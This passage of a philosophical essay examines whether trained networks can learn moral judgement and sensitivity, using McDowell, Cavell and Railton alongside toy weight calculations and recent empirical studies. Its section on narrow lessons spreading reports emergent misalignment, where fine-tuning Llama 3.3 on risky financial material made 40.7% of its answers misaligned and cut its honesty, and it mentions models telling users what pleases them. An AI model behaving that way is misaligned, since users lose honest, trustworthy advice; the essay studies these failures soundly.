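For a better account he turns to the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who was writing about words. People learn a word in a few contexts and then use it in new ones, and no rules guarantee that they will all extend it in the same way. They mostly do, because they share interests, feelings, a sense of humour, and a sense of what is outrageous, what is similar to what else, and what counts as a rebuke or as forgiveness. Wittgenstein called all this a form of life. Cavell says that human speech and community rest on "nothing more, but nothing less, than this".

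Many people find this alarming, because 1002 seems to be the right answer whatever anyone feels about it. McDowell agrees that it is the right answer. He thinks people are alarmed because they want a guarantee that no human practice has, including arithmetic. So a person who has run out of arguments about a hard moral case, and can only say "But don't you see?", may still be right. She can also keep trying to persuade her listener by describing the case differently or explaining the point of the concept she is using, and the listener may come to see what she means without proof.

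McDowell's account also explains why moral teaching can be so brief. A pupil sees what to do in a few cases, hears some talk about why, and then handles new cases alone. On this account, she can do so because she already reacts to people much as her teachers do, and the lessons only sharpen and extend her sense of which situations are alike. She doesn't have to work out a hidden universal formula from so little teaching, which would take an extraordinary guess.

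### Examples without the shared reactions

If McDowell is right that nobody can write down the rules of morality, neural networks seem to have an advantage over top-down systems, because they can learn without such rules. But the rest of his argument is a problem for them. If a few examples are enough only because the pupil shares a form of life with her teachers, a learner that does not share it has only the examples, and any finite set of examples is consistent with more than one way of judging new cases. Suppose ten features of an act could matter, and each is either present or absent, which makes 1,024 kinds of act. A learner that knows whether 1,000 of them are right or wrong still has about 16.8 million ways to classify the other 24.

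The two-feature program could not learn whether harm or broken promises mattered if every act in its training set had both features or neither, and this affects its answers to new acts. Suppose that 88% of the people who judged the training acts called those with both features wrong, and 12% called those with neither wrong. The program can predict these shares with a weight of 4 on harm, a weight of 0 on broken promises and a bias of −2, since the scores are then 2 and −2, which the sigmoid turns into 0.88 and 0.12. With the same bias, weights of 0 and 4 work equally well, as do any two weights that add up to 4.

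| Act | Weights 4 and 0 | Weights 0 and 4 | Weights 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes harm and breaks a promise | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Causes harm only | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Breaks a promise only | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

All three programs fit the training examples perfectly, but they disagree about a new act that injures a stranger and breaks no promise. The program with weights 4 and 0 classifies the act as wrong, as confidently as it classifies any training example. The program with weights 0 and 4 classifies it as acceptable with equal confidence, and the program with equal weights gives no verdict either way.

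The starting weights determine which of these programs training produces. The two features always have the same value in the training set, so every correction changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays the same. The examples determine only the sum of the weights, which is 4 here. If both weights start at 0, they end at 2 and 2. If they start at 2 and −2, they end at 4 and 0, and if they start at −2 and 2, they end at 0 and 4.

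The way people write down the cases also matters. If the programmer records harm as 2 instead of 1, corrections move the weight on harm twice as fast. If the weights start at zero, the program then gives harm alone a probability of 0.77 and a broken promise alone 0.23, although the acts and the judgements are the same. Larger networks involve many more such choices, and most of the people who make them are not thinking about morality.

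A child also has a starting point, and the examples she learns from leave just as much undecided about new cases. But when she sees someone in tears, the tears hold her attention and her parents'. In McDowell's view, people can teach one another with a few examples because their starting points are similar. The objection to networks is that nothing guarantees this similarity between a network and the people who train it.

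The program is in one respect easier to predict than the pupil who wrote 1004, because its weights already fix its answer to every possible case, and anybody can read them and work out the answers. McDowell allows that knowledge of a person's physiology could support predictions in a similar way. But nobody can work out more than a small part of the behaviour of a network with billions of weights this way, so developers have to rely mostly on tests. A record of passed tests, like the pupil's correct answers up to 1000, does not guarantee the right answer in the next case.

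McDowell also imagines a pupil who writes 1002 and 1004 correctly but feels that habit has taken over, and no longer sees the numbers as continuing in the same way. We expect that people will not end up like this either, so our confidence in them covers more than their answers. This matters for the agency question, but the competence question requires only that the network give the right answers.

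### Do wrong acts have anything in common?

Jackson, Pettit and Smith have an argument that would make moral judgement easier for networks to learn. They reject the shapelessness thesis, which says that right acts have nothing in common that can be stated in non-moral terms, and that the same is true of wrong acts. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, explains that uncodifiability implies this thesis, because if all right acts shared some non-moral property, such as producing the most happiness, someone could state it as a principle.

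Wittgenstein's remarks about games offer some support for shapelessness. Tennis resembles baseball in one way, and baseball resembles some board game in another, but no feature is common to all games except being a game. The word "wrong" may work the same way, with only overlapping similarities connecting lying, stealing and cruelty.

Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that even games share something, because each has at least one feature from a certain list. They argue that there must be such a list because nobody has met every game, yet after enough examples people can say whether an unfamiliar activity is one. They think the best explanation is that people have learned what games have in common, however complicated it may be. If the same is true of "wrong", there is a pattern in the acts themselves, and a network could find it without sharing anybody's reactions.

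Tsu defends shapelessness with several replies. Following the philosopher Jay Garfield, he argues that people could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear, and that it would then be odd that nobody has managed to state one. He also cites the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's finding that people take longer to recognise that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, which suggests that they learn what typical birds are like and not what all birds share. Tsu's other evidence comes from work on default reasoning. People who hear that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety flies, but they withdraw the conclusion when they hear that Tweety is a penguin. They seem to know a generalisation and when to drop it, without knowing anything that is true of every bird.

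Garfield's point looks weaker now than it did when Tsu wrote. Networks learn to recognise faces using patterns that no one can put into words, so a pattern can be learnable without being short or clear. Rosch's results don't clearly support shapelessness either. On Churchland's picture, all recognisable thefts would share the feature of being nearer to a person's prototype of stealing than to her other prototypes, even if specifying that feature takes a long calculation.

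Tsu's best reply comes from McDowell. Wrong acts may be united by the way people respond to them, which someone looking only at the acts would never find. Tsu gives the example of an elderly Chinese man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese onlooker sees an act of filial piety. A foreigner could watch several such dances and notice what they have in common, such as the costumes and the parents, and still not understand why anyone calls them pious. He then could not recognise other pious acts that involve no dancing.

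Jackson, Pettit and Smith also find it incredible that people could apply one word so consistently to acts with no underlying pattern. Tsu replies that people apply the word "jade" to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry. The example shows that consistent use does not require a deep similarity. It also shows a difficulty for neural networks, since a learner that had seen only jadeite, and knew nothing about jewellers, would have no reason to think that nephrite counted as jade.

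Tsu describes his defence as limited, and it does not show that shapelessness is true. McDowell claims only that wrong acts need not share a non-moral feature, while Jackson, Pettit and Smith have to show that wrong acts must share one. On the evidence, McDowell's claim is safer.

This dispute matters less for machines than one might expect. If there is a pattern in the acts, a network could find it given enough varied examples. If the pattern is in people's responses, a network could try to learn those, since they are regular enough for people to predict one another. It would then need a great deal of information about people, and a list of acts with verdicts would be the wrong sort of training set. Väyrynen (2014) argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that, in so far as shapelessness is plausible, general factors not specific to evaluation can explain it. This is another reason not to treat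 morality as a special obstacle, because moral words would then share a difficulty with other words, and language models have learned to use many of those other words.

### Judging a new case by old ones

Perhaps a learner does not need a general pattern. Harman (2005), in *Moral particularism and transduction*, asks whether someone can reasonably judge a particular case without first accepting a general principle, even a tacit one. Transduction is inference directly from old cases to a new one. Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of learning from samples, shows that it can work better than forming a generalisation and then applying it. Harman concludes that transduction can be a reasonable way to reach moral judgements, but he leaves open whether people use it. Alizadeh and colleagues had models do something similar by choosing a label for each claim in light of all the other labelled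 claims.

A simple version of the idea is to find the most similar old case and copy its verdict. In the training set with two features, acts that cause harm and break a promise are wrong, and acts that do neither are not. A new act that causes harm but breaks no promise differs from each kind in one feature, so it is equally similar to both and the method gives no answer. To break the tie and judge the act wrong, the learner has to give harm more weight than promise-breaking. Harman's method therefore needs no principle, but it still needs a sense of what is similar to what, which is on Cavell's list of things that people share.

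### Human writing as a background

The two-feature program started with arbitrary weights, but a language model starts its moral training with the weights from pre-training. The text it learned from is full of the things Cavell mentions, such as rebukes and forgiveness, so human writing could supply much of the missing background by giving the model a starting point already close to ours. The moral judgements that Alizadeh and colleagues elicited from pre-trained models support this idea.

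A model can predict outrage competently without feeling it, as long as its predictions stay accurate. A more practical worry is that people rarely write down what everyone around them takes for granted, so a model trained on text may not learn it. Some communities also produce far more writing than others, so a model might learn how one community judges new cases and apply that to all of them.

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this by giving 13 open-weight models, with at most 70 billion parameters each, moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They translated some of the questions from English or Chinese collections into the other languages. Another collection, UNIMORAL, had gathered dilemmas and judgements separately from speakers of each language. The researchers scored agreement with the human judgements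 from 0 to 1 using weighted F1, which takes account of how common each answer is.

| Language | Agreement with judgements from speakers of that language |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Translation cannot explain these gaps, because the UNIMORAL questions were not translated. The models did no better in Chinese on the questions labelled by Chinese annotators. Their highest score there was 0.51, in Russian, and their scores in English, Chinese and Spanish were only slightly lower.

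The gaps fit the idea that the models judge new cases as English writers would, whatever language they are using, but they also fit the simpler idea that the models understand Hindi badly. The models' explanations give some support to the first idea. Farid and colleagues took explanations from the best-performing model and had another model sort them by ethical theory. The explanations appealed mostly to consequences in five of the six languages, and most often to duty in Hindi. An expert checked 40 of the classifications and largely agreed with them. A model that had absorbed each community's outlook would probably give more varied explanations, although explanations are a poor guide to what produced a verdict, in both models and people.

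Farid and colleagues also checked whether models repeat moral passages from their training text, using OLMo 2, whose training text can be searched. In 26,382 English answers, only about 3% of the wording matched the training text exactly, and correct and incorrect answers matched it about equally often. The model was evidently not reciting, though a search for exact matches would miss paraphrases.

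Language affects people's moral judgements too. Albert Costa and colleagues reported in 2014 that people were more willing to push the man off the footbridge when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. Learning that language presumably did not give them a different morality, so giving different verdicts in different languages does not by itself show that someone has no settled moral outlook.

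### Do a model's judgements fit together?

A model's judgements should be consistent with one another as well as with people's. If it rates act A worse than act B and B worse than act C, it should rate A worse than C, a property called transitivity. If it instead rates C worse than A, no ranking of the three acts could produce its answers.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models for this. They used one-sentence descriptions of wrongs, each of which breached one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being. In one, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, and in another, the US ambassador jokes in Britain about how stupid Americans are. The researchers showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked for the number of the worse one. They used six sets of seven wrongs, from more to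 less serious, and presented all 21 pairs in each set in both orders. This gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model instead of asking repeatedly and counting the answers.

They then compared each set of choices with three standards. The weakest requires only that one ranking predict the model's more probable answer to every pair, and 36 of the 60 sets met it. A stricter standard requires the model to follow that ranking with a probability of at least 90% on every pair. Only eight sets met it, six of them from GPT-5.2.

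The remaining standard allows a model to switch between rankings. A set of choices meets it if some mixture of rankings could produce those choices. For example, a person might rank three acts A, B, C on a third of days, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. She would then pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times out of three. Overall her choices form a cycle, though each day's ranking is orderly. Only 13 of the 60 met the standard.

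Compared with random answering, 36 out of 60 is a good result. There are 2,097,152 ways to answer 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them (0.24%) follow a ranking, so a model that answered at random would almost never pass. The models' choices therefore have a good deal of structure.

The effect of order is harder to excuse. Swapping which description came first changed the ranking, or the places where the choices failed to form one, in 26 of the 30 combinations of a model and a set of wrongs. Some of these changes may be small, because two neighbouring wrongs trading places is enough to count. Others were large. In one set, the model Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs, but sixth when the order was reversed.

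Rankings also differed between the more and less serious sets of wrongs, which McDowell would not see as a fault. He thinks that a good person has no ranking of concerns fixed in advance of every situation. Loyalty might matter more than fairness in one case and less in another. But the order in which somebody mentions two wrongs is not a fact about either of them, so it should not affect how we judge them.

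When the researchers averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, the problem seemed to disappear. Four of the five models now had a single ranking, and all four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as did most people in a similar experiment. Wasson and colleagues call this apparent consistency an illusion created by averaging. In the models' defence, averaging may remove a bias towards one position on the page, but a person who asks a model for advice usually asks once and gets an answer that hasn't been averaged.

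The models in the experiment had to answer without reasoning first, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more orderly. A consistent ranking would also not be enough to show moral competence, because a model that always condemned the longer sentence would have a perfectly consistent ranking.

The evidence on whether people's moral judgements are consistent is mixed. Wasson and colleagues cite an experiment in which human moral judgements were transitive once the researchers allowed for ordinary variation in people's answers. But they also cite work showing that people's moral judgements change, and sometimes reverse, with the order of the cases and the wording of the question. They say it is unsettled whether these effects are larger in models than in people. Researchers can read a model's probabilities in one go, but they have to estimate a person's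 by asking repeatedly, and the person may remember earlier answers.

People have an advantage over models in how they respond when someone points out an inconsistency, though the evidence does not show that people are consistent and models are not. If a friend points out that a woman condemned in one neighbour what she excused in another, she will usually feel that she owes an explanation, and she may change one of the verdicts for good. A model may also revise its answer when somebody objects, but models tend to say what pleases users, so the revision is weak evidence that the model has recognised the inconsistency.

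### When a narrow lesson spreads

The clearest evidence of how networks generalize from examples comes from studies of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as computer code with security flaws, could make it behave badly on tasks unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

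*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) produced the effect in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, by fine-tuning it on risky financial material. After the fine-tuning, the share of its answers on a general test that counted as misaligned rose from 0% to 40.7%. Its average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

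This resembles what happened to the two-feature program. Suppose all the bad examples concern money and could also ruin the person who follows them. "Be reckless about money" fits every example, and so does "be reckless". A developer who wanted the model to learn the first rule could get the second, or something in between, and couldn't tell which from the training examples. Llama learned something in between, since more than half of its answers were still acceptable.

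Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, investigated what determines how far the damage from narrow fine-tuning spreads. They found that it spreads broadly but affects some test questions much more than others. They tried several learning schedules to see whether the model could learn the narrow lesson equally well without the broad damage, but found no strong example of this. However, the model's internal activity on a test question before the fine-tuning could help predict how badly it would do on that question afterwards. In the two-feature program, too, the state of the weights before training determined the outcome where the examples left it open.

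The fine-tuning does not seem to erase what the model had learned about honesty. The researchers who retrained Llama had found a pattern of internal activity that went with honest answers in the original model, and they strengthened this pattern in the retrained model as it answered. Two versions of this method reduced the share of misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% and 20.8%, and raised the honesty score to 79.4% and 74.6%, higher than the original model's. The researchers conclude that the pattern for honesty had stayed in the same place in the network. The bad examples apparently changed how much the model relied on it.

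One possible explanation for the spread is the model's background in human writing. In stories and news reports, a person who knowingly gives ruinous advice is seldom a good friend or an honest witness. Railton's students made the same kind of inference when one act by a friend made them trust that friend less in general. A model that has learned from human writing which faults go together may take on the others when it is trained in one. This is a conjecture, though it fits the finding that a model's earlier state helps to predict the damage. If it is true, a few bad examples spread because of the same background that lets a model extend a few good ones sensibly.

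People can be corrupted in this way too. A trainee at a crooked brokerage who learns to sell worthless shares may find it easier to lie at home. But she knows she is doing it for the commission, which gives her a reason to stop when she leaves the office. Llama had only the examples, and nothing in them showed that the recklessness was meant to be limited to money.

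## Can a trained network notice what matters morally in a situation?

Moral sensitivity is the ability to notice which features of a situation matter morally and to respond to them. Before a girl can judge that a man is unfairly pushing to the front of a queue, she has to notice him, see that he is pushing in rather than returning to a place his wife is keeping for him, and recognise that the colour of his coat is irrelevant. A learner without this ability could have perfectly consistent views about fairness and still overlook most of the unfairness around it.

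### What a kind person sees

McDowell bases his account of virtue on this ability. He says a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations require of her, which he compares to perception. A lioness defending her cubs acts on instinct, so she is courageous only in a manner of speaking. She isn't acting on the thought that the situation requires it. A kind person does act for that reason, although she may never put it into words, and she may think of what she does simply as the thing to do rather than as kind.

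Kindness takes more than noticing people's feelings, as in the case of the teacher who gave the class prize to a weak essay. Because feelings and fairness can conflict in any situation, McDowell concludes that nobody can be fully kind without also being fair, and that the same goes for every other virtue. In his view, the names of the virtues refer to different uses of one complex sensitivity. If he is right, a network trained only on examples of kindness would not learn even kindness.

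A person may also notice several facts that bear on what to do. Suppose a woman is about to leave for a party when she learns that a friend is in trouble and would welcome some comfort. She enjoys parties and cares about her friends, so either concern could explain what she does next. In McDowell's account, what she does depends on which fact she sees as salient, meaning the one that stands out to her as the reason to act. Since he rejects fixed rankings of concerns, he thinks good judgement is largely a matter of seeing the right fact as salient.

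McDowell adds that the salient fact silences the others rather than merely outweighing them. The party would normally be a good reason to go out, but tonight it is no reason at all. A woman who stayed with her friend while longing to be at the party would have done the right thing, and most people would call her a good friend, but McDowell, following Aristotle, counts this as self-control rather than virtue.

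Railton defines sensitivity more plainly, as a robust and reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond to them appropriately. The definition doesn't mention feelings. He thinks a machine could work out what people feel and want from their behaviour, and give weight to their wants in its decisions, without feeling anything itself. People already deal with agents of roughly this kind, such as universities and governments, which have no feelings and no single consciousness but can hold themselves to norms and keep agreements.

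A test could in principle establish that a machine has sensitivity in Railton's sense, so sensitivity fits the competence question. Whether the machine sees the friend's trouble *as a reason*, in the way McDowell describes, belongs more to the agency question. But salience matters for competence too. A machine could detect every relevant fact, list the party and the friend's trouble side by side, and still be unable to determine whether to stay at home.

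### What a vignette has already done

Networks learn much of their explicit moral training from short descriptions. Some are a single line, like Delphi's examples about the bear. Others are vignettes, which are brief stories that usually end by asking what somebody should do. The objection to them is that whoever wrote the description has already done the noticing. Here is an invented vignette of the usual kind:

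> Dana works in a care home. She discovers that her colleague Tom signed for an elderly resident's heart tablets without giving them to him. Tom is a single father and is afraid of losing his job. Should Dana report him?

Here is something closer to a record of the same afternoon:

> At 14:05 Dana hangs up her coat. It is raining and the lift is out of order again. Next week's rota is on the board. At 14:10 Mr Osei is asleep by the window with one slipper off. The television is showing a cookery programme. The sill holds a newspaper, a plant and a paper cup with three white tablets and a yellow one in it. At 14:20 Tom is on the phone in the corridor. He says he can't leave early twice in one week and asks if the nursery could try his mother. At 14:25 Mrs Lind wants the radio, and Dana finds it under a cushion. At 14:40 Dana looks for a pen and finds one on top of the medicine chart. Tom's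 initials are beside "Osei, 13:00". At 15:15 the cleaner empties the bins and wipes the sills. The plant is back in its place and the cup is gone.

The record contains no mention of lying, neglect or discovery. To get from the record to the vignette, Dana has to connect a cup she saw at 14:10 with initials she saw half an hour later. She also has to consider other explanations, since the tablets might be the evening dose, or Tom might have left them for Mr Osei to take when he woke up. In the vignette, the word "discovers" rules these out. The vignette also ends with a question, but the record doesn't, so Dana could go home without knowing there was anything to decide.

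If Dana is fond of Tom, she also has a motive for not making the connection. A kind person in her place would have to see that Mr Osei's right to his medicine matters more than sparing Tom a painful conversation. McDowell warns that selfish fantasy distorts people's view of moral matters, and a network has the advantage of not having to keep working with Tom.

Kilov and colleagues, in the 2025 paper that criticised ready-made scenarios, list five ways in which vignettes "pre-highlight" what matters. Vignette writers include only details with obvious moral importance, describe them with words like "steal", "lie" or "save", frame the story as a dilemma, and leave out anything eye-catching but irrelevant, such as the weather. Readers also assume that whatever a story mentions is there for a purpose. Even the record of Dana's afternoon invites this assumption. It mentions four tablets in a cup,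 so a reader will suspect that they matter, whereas a camera on the wall would also have recorded irrelevant details such as the carpet.

Training on examples without irrelevant details doesn't teach a learner to ignore such details. If the two-feature program is given a third feature, "it is raining", but no training example mentions rain, that feature is always 0. The correction to its weight is a multiple of the feature, so it is also 0, and the weight never changes from its starting value. Suppose that value is −3, and that training has produced a weight of 4 on harm and a bias of −2. A harmful act on a dry day scores 2, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.88 that the act is wrong. The same act in the rain scores −1, which gives a probability of 0.27, so the program no longer classifies it as wrong.

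A language model is much less likely to make this mistake, because its pre-training included a great deal of text about rain. But the people who wrote that text had also chosen what to mention. Novelists, for example, tend to mention rain when it suits the scene. A model can learn from this what writers find worth mentioning, which is useful, but picking the paper cup out of everything on the window sill is a different skill.

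### Models compared with people

Kilov and colleagues tested five parts of moral competence. Respondents read a story and named up to five morally relevant features. They then divided 100 points among the features according to importance, explained why each one mattered, said what the person in the story should do, and said what further information would help. (McDowell might object to the points, since the woman who stays with her friend gives the party none.)

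The researchers gave this task to six language models: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3. Newer models have since replaced all of them. The first experiment used 12 stories from published collections, including Kohlberg's story about Heinz and the drug. Twenty-two lay people answered the same questions, and 590 others picked the better of two answers on each of the five parts.

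To turn these choices into scores, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each respondent a strength, β, and assumes that

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

The sigmoid of the difference between two strengths gives the probability that an assessor prefers one answer to the other. The lay answers have a strength of 0, and GPT-4o had a strength of 0.33 for identifying relevant features, so an assessor would prefer GPT-4o's list to the lay person's about 58% of the time.

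In the first experiment, no model did clearly worse than the lay people on any of the five parts, and each model did clearly better on at least one. But the stories had been public for years, and they were the kind of vignettes that make it easy to notice what matters morally. For the second experiment, the researchers started with 351 unpublished stories about everyday life, chose 30, and had GPT-4o remove morally loaded words and add irrelevant details. A moral philosopher then picked the best 12.

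In one of these stories, Ethan visits a home to see whether the family should adopt a cat. The day is warm and it has recently rained. The three children are thin, their clothes have holes, and boxes and bags cover the floors. The children try to hug him, a train goes by, and dogs bark. He reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat and tells his boss what he saw. She tells him not to tell anyone else. The question is what else he should do. The word "neglect" never appears, so a reader has to notice that the children's welfare may matter more than the cat's.

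This time the researchers also collected answers from professional philosophers, and 586 new assessors compared the results. The table converts the strengths for identifying relevant features into the chance that an assessor would prefer the model's list to the lay person's.

| Model | Published stories | New, cluttered stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
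| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |

Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, but it is partial, since three of the six models did worse than the lay people and the other three did about as well. Claude and Gemini were also worse at judging how important the features were. No model differed clearly from the lay people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better at saying what further information would help. The models' weaknesses were mostly in noticing and weighing morally relevant features, which fits the objection to vignettes.

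The researchers compared each model's first answer with the best of several human answers to each story, which makes the models' success in the first experiment more impressive and their failure in the second less damning. Clutter was also not the only difference between the two sets of stories. The published stories may have been in the models' training data, while the new ones were unfamiliar and contained fewer moral words, so the experiments can't show which change caused the drop. GPT-4o had also edited the new stories, which may have helped it ignore details it had added.

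The philosophers did no better than the lay people on any of the five parts. Lay people may notice as much as philosophers do, or the assessors, who were also lay people, may not have recognised better answers. The assessors may also have preferred one style of writing to another, regardless of content. All 12 stories were about dilemmas between individuals, so the results are weak evidence about institutions or politics.

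### Answers that survive distraction

Comparing models with people is slow and expensive, and it is becoming less reliable because some people use AI to write their answers to online surveys. One study found that this affected up to 45% of submissions. Researchers can test a model without human judges by adding something irrelevant to a question and checking whether the model's answer changes.

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant stories affect a model's moral judgments. The model read a short pleasant, neutral or unpleasant story, about a picnic or a foul smell for example, and then a moral question about something that happened later. Some questions had an obvious answer, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. On these questions, unpleasant stories lowered the probability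 that Llama 3.2, with 3 billion weights, gave to the right answer by over 30% on average.

Neutral stories lowered it in Llama too, and across the four models the gap between unpleasant and neutral stories was never much more than 10%. So some of the drop came from putting any unrelated story before the question. Three of the models were small. The fourth, GPT-4.1, picked the right action less often after unpleasant stories when the answer was obvious, but showed no clear shift when it judged other people's conduct. People may have a similar weakness. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more helpful after smelling cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, though critics dispute what such experiments show.

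The more optimistic result comes from *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, July 2026). The study introduced MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 stories that GPT-5.4 wrote to cover five moral concerns, such as care and loyalty, in settings from family life to public institutions. Kilov and colleagues gave eight models each story alone and in five noisy versions. Three versions began with a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant story from Shaw and colleagues, one scattered irrelevant details through the text, and one put an unrelated chat before it. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all from the first half of 2026. The models only had to list the morally relevant features.

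To compare two lists, the researchers used a separate program that turns each feature into 4,096 numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. The similarity between two such rows of numbers, *a* and *b*, is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each feature on one list gets the score of its closest match on the other, and the average of these scores measures how well the list survived. The researchers did this in both directions, because the lists often had different lengths.

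The average similarity for the eight models ranged from 0.80 to 0.86. As a baseline for a bad score, the researchers also compared each model's answers to unrelated stories, which gave averages between 0.57 and 0.69. Each of the eight models stayed at least 0.16 above its own baseline in every noisy version. A much smaller model, with half a billion weights, fell to about 0.61 or lower in several versions, so the measure can detect a serious failure.

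The noise did change how many features the models listed, in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noisy version. Kilov and colleagues think the models mostly split or merged the same points, but they acknowledge that their measure may be too coarse to show real moral changes. A small calculation suggests why this matters. Suppose a model lists eight features of Anika's dilemma, one of the stories in the set. Anika wants to pay an agency to look after her ageing relatives, partly because the family's New Year ritual for sharing out the work puts pressure on the same women every time. Suppose the noisy version makes the model forget the unfair burden on the women, but the other seven features match well, at 0.87 each. The forgotten one finds only a poor match, at 0.62. The average is still 0.84. The model could lose the very fact that McDowell's kind person would see as salient and still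 match the average score of the eight models. (The matching scores are invented.)

The researchers also asked each question three times and pooled the features, so a point counted even if the model mentioned it in only one answer. Someone who asks for advice usually sees one answer and might miss that point.

### Agreement and stability

The 2025 and 2026 studies tested different things, though their results look contradictory. In 2025, human assessors compared the models' lists with people's lists. In 2026, the researchers compared the models' lists with the same models' earlier lists, and nobody judged the quality of either. Their claim that models do well on clean stories came from previous research.

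A test of stability is easy to run on a thousand stories and doesn't depend on the assessors' taste. It is good at catching a model that is distracted by irrelevant details. But a model that answered every question with "honesty, fairness and harm" would pass perfectly, as Kilov and colleagues point out. So would a model that always overlooked the same moral consideration. In one of the stories from 2025, Julian's grandmother serves him octopus at her birthday dinner, a week after he finished a book about how intelligent octopuses are. A model that never gave animals any moral weight would pass by mentioning the grandmother's feelings every time, whatever irrelevant details were added, without ever raising the octopus's welfare.

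Human assessors could catch that blind spot unless they shared it. But they might mark a model down for noticing something important that most people overlook, such as the octopus. Railton's definition requires the features to be relevant, and a feature can be popular or stable without being relevant.

The kind of clutter also differed. In 2025, the researchers removed moral language from the stories. For MORPH-1K, they favoured stories that scored high on moral vocabulary, then told GPT-5.4 to add details without changing the original wording. In the noisy version of Anika's story, a clock ticks, chairs creak and a spoon taps a glass. These details do little to hide the moral question, because the story still ends by saying that she must decide whether respecting family structures is an obligation or whether loyalty can mean changing inherited roles. Another added detail, that Anika works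 as a nurse, is arguably relevant to who should look after the old people. Two experts checked 30 of the altered stories and almost always agreed that the additions were irrelevant.

The 2026 study is therefore good evidence that recent models can ignore background noise when they have time to reason, but weaker evidence that they would notice something nobody had described in moral terms. The studies have no model in common, so part of the difference in results may come from improvements in the models. Testing the 2026 models on stories like Ethan's would help to settle this.

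Both studies also asked the models to list what was morally relevant, which implied that there was something to find, whereas nobody asks Dana that question when she walks past the window sill.

### Pictures, long afternoons and unprompted noticing

A photograph contains more unselected detail than a story, and researchers have begun to test models on images. The test material is usually simple. *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes two collections. *Moralise* has 2,528 real photographs, each labelled "morally wrong" or "not morally wrong", and the other has 4,640 artificial images paired with text. According to *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026), *Moralise* also records whether the wrong appears mainly in the picture or in the words, so researchers can tell which one a model has trouble with.

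The early results are poor. Park, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-SCALE*, paired each image with several possible actions and asked models to rate them, to test whether the models could judge how each action fitted the scene. When people clearly thought one action worse than another, the models put the two in the same order only 53% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models often described the scene correctly, but their ratings did not reflect the description. Railton's definition requires both detecting a feature and responding to it, and the models seem to do only the first. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models reason worse about moral questions and show more demographic bias when the information comes as an image. Its explanation is that safety training done in language does not carry over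 to vision.

A still photograph is selective too, since somebody pointed the camera. Live scenes and long-running situations are harder, because a fact can become important after it has gone by. The cup on the sill means nothing in particular at 14:10, but by 14:40 it may tell someone who remembers it that Mr Osei has missed his medicine. Neither sensitivity study tested this kind of case. MORPH-1K put unrelated chats before the story, so forgetting them did no harm.

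Some researchers do test models as agents, which act through software tools over several steps. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* scores agents on whether their decisions are orderly. For example, an agent may change its verdict once as the stakes rise, but may not keep switching back and forth. An agent's rate of violations moved by up to 48 percentage points when the only change was to the setting that controls how random its choices are, so a result for a model in one set-up may not hold in another. The test would also miss an agent that overlooked the tablets every time, because its decisions would be perfectly orderly.

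Railton suggests training that is closer to Dana's afternoon than to the vignette. Machines could watch many hours of human behaviour, as infants do, and learn to predict the next instant, then the next second, then the next minute. They could also work as apprentices. A self-driving car, for instance, could learn from a crowded car park at holiday time when to push forward and when to give way. Railton says he has no expertise in building such systems.

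A machine trained to predict would be rewarded for noticing whatever affects what happens next, and at 14:20 Tom's phone call is probably a better guide to the next hour than the cup. If nobody notices the cup, the cleaner throws it away and the afternoon continues as usual, so the machine would learn to expect that. If Mr Osei became ill that night, a machine that predicted far enough ahead could learn that the tablets mattered. If he didn't, it would have to learn this from someone who already knew what a full cup beside a signed chart might mean.

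## Does learning to judge teach a network how to act?

Suppose Dana does notice the tablets and decides she must speak to Tom. She could still do it badly, by accusing him in front of the residents, hinting so gently that he misses the point, or putting it off until she has gone home. A network trained on verdicts might give the correct verdict, that she should speak up, but many people who know they should speak up are still bad at it.

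### Virtue as a skill

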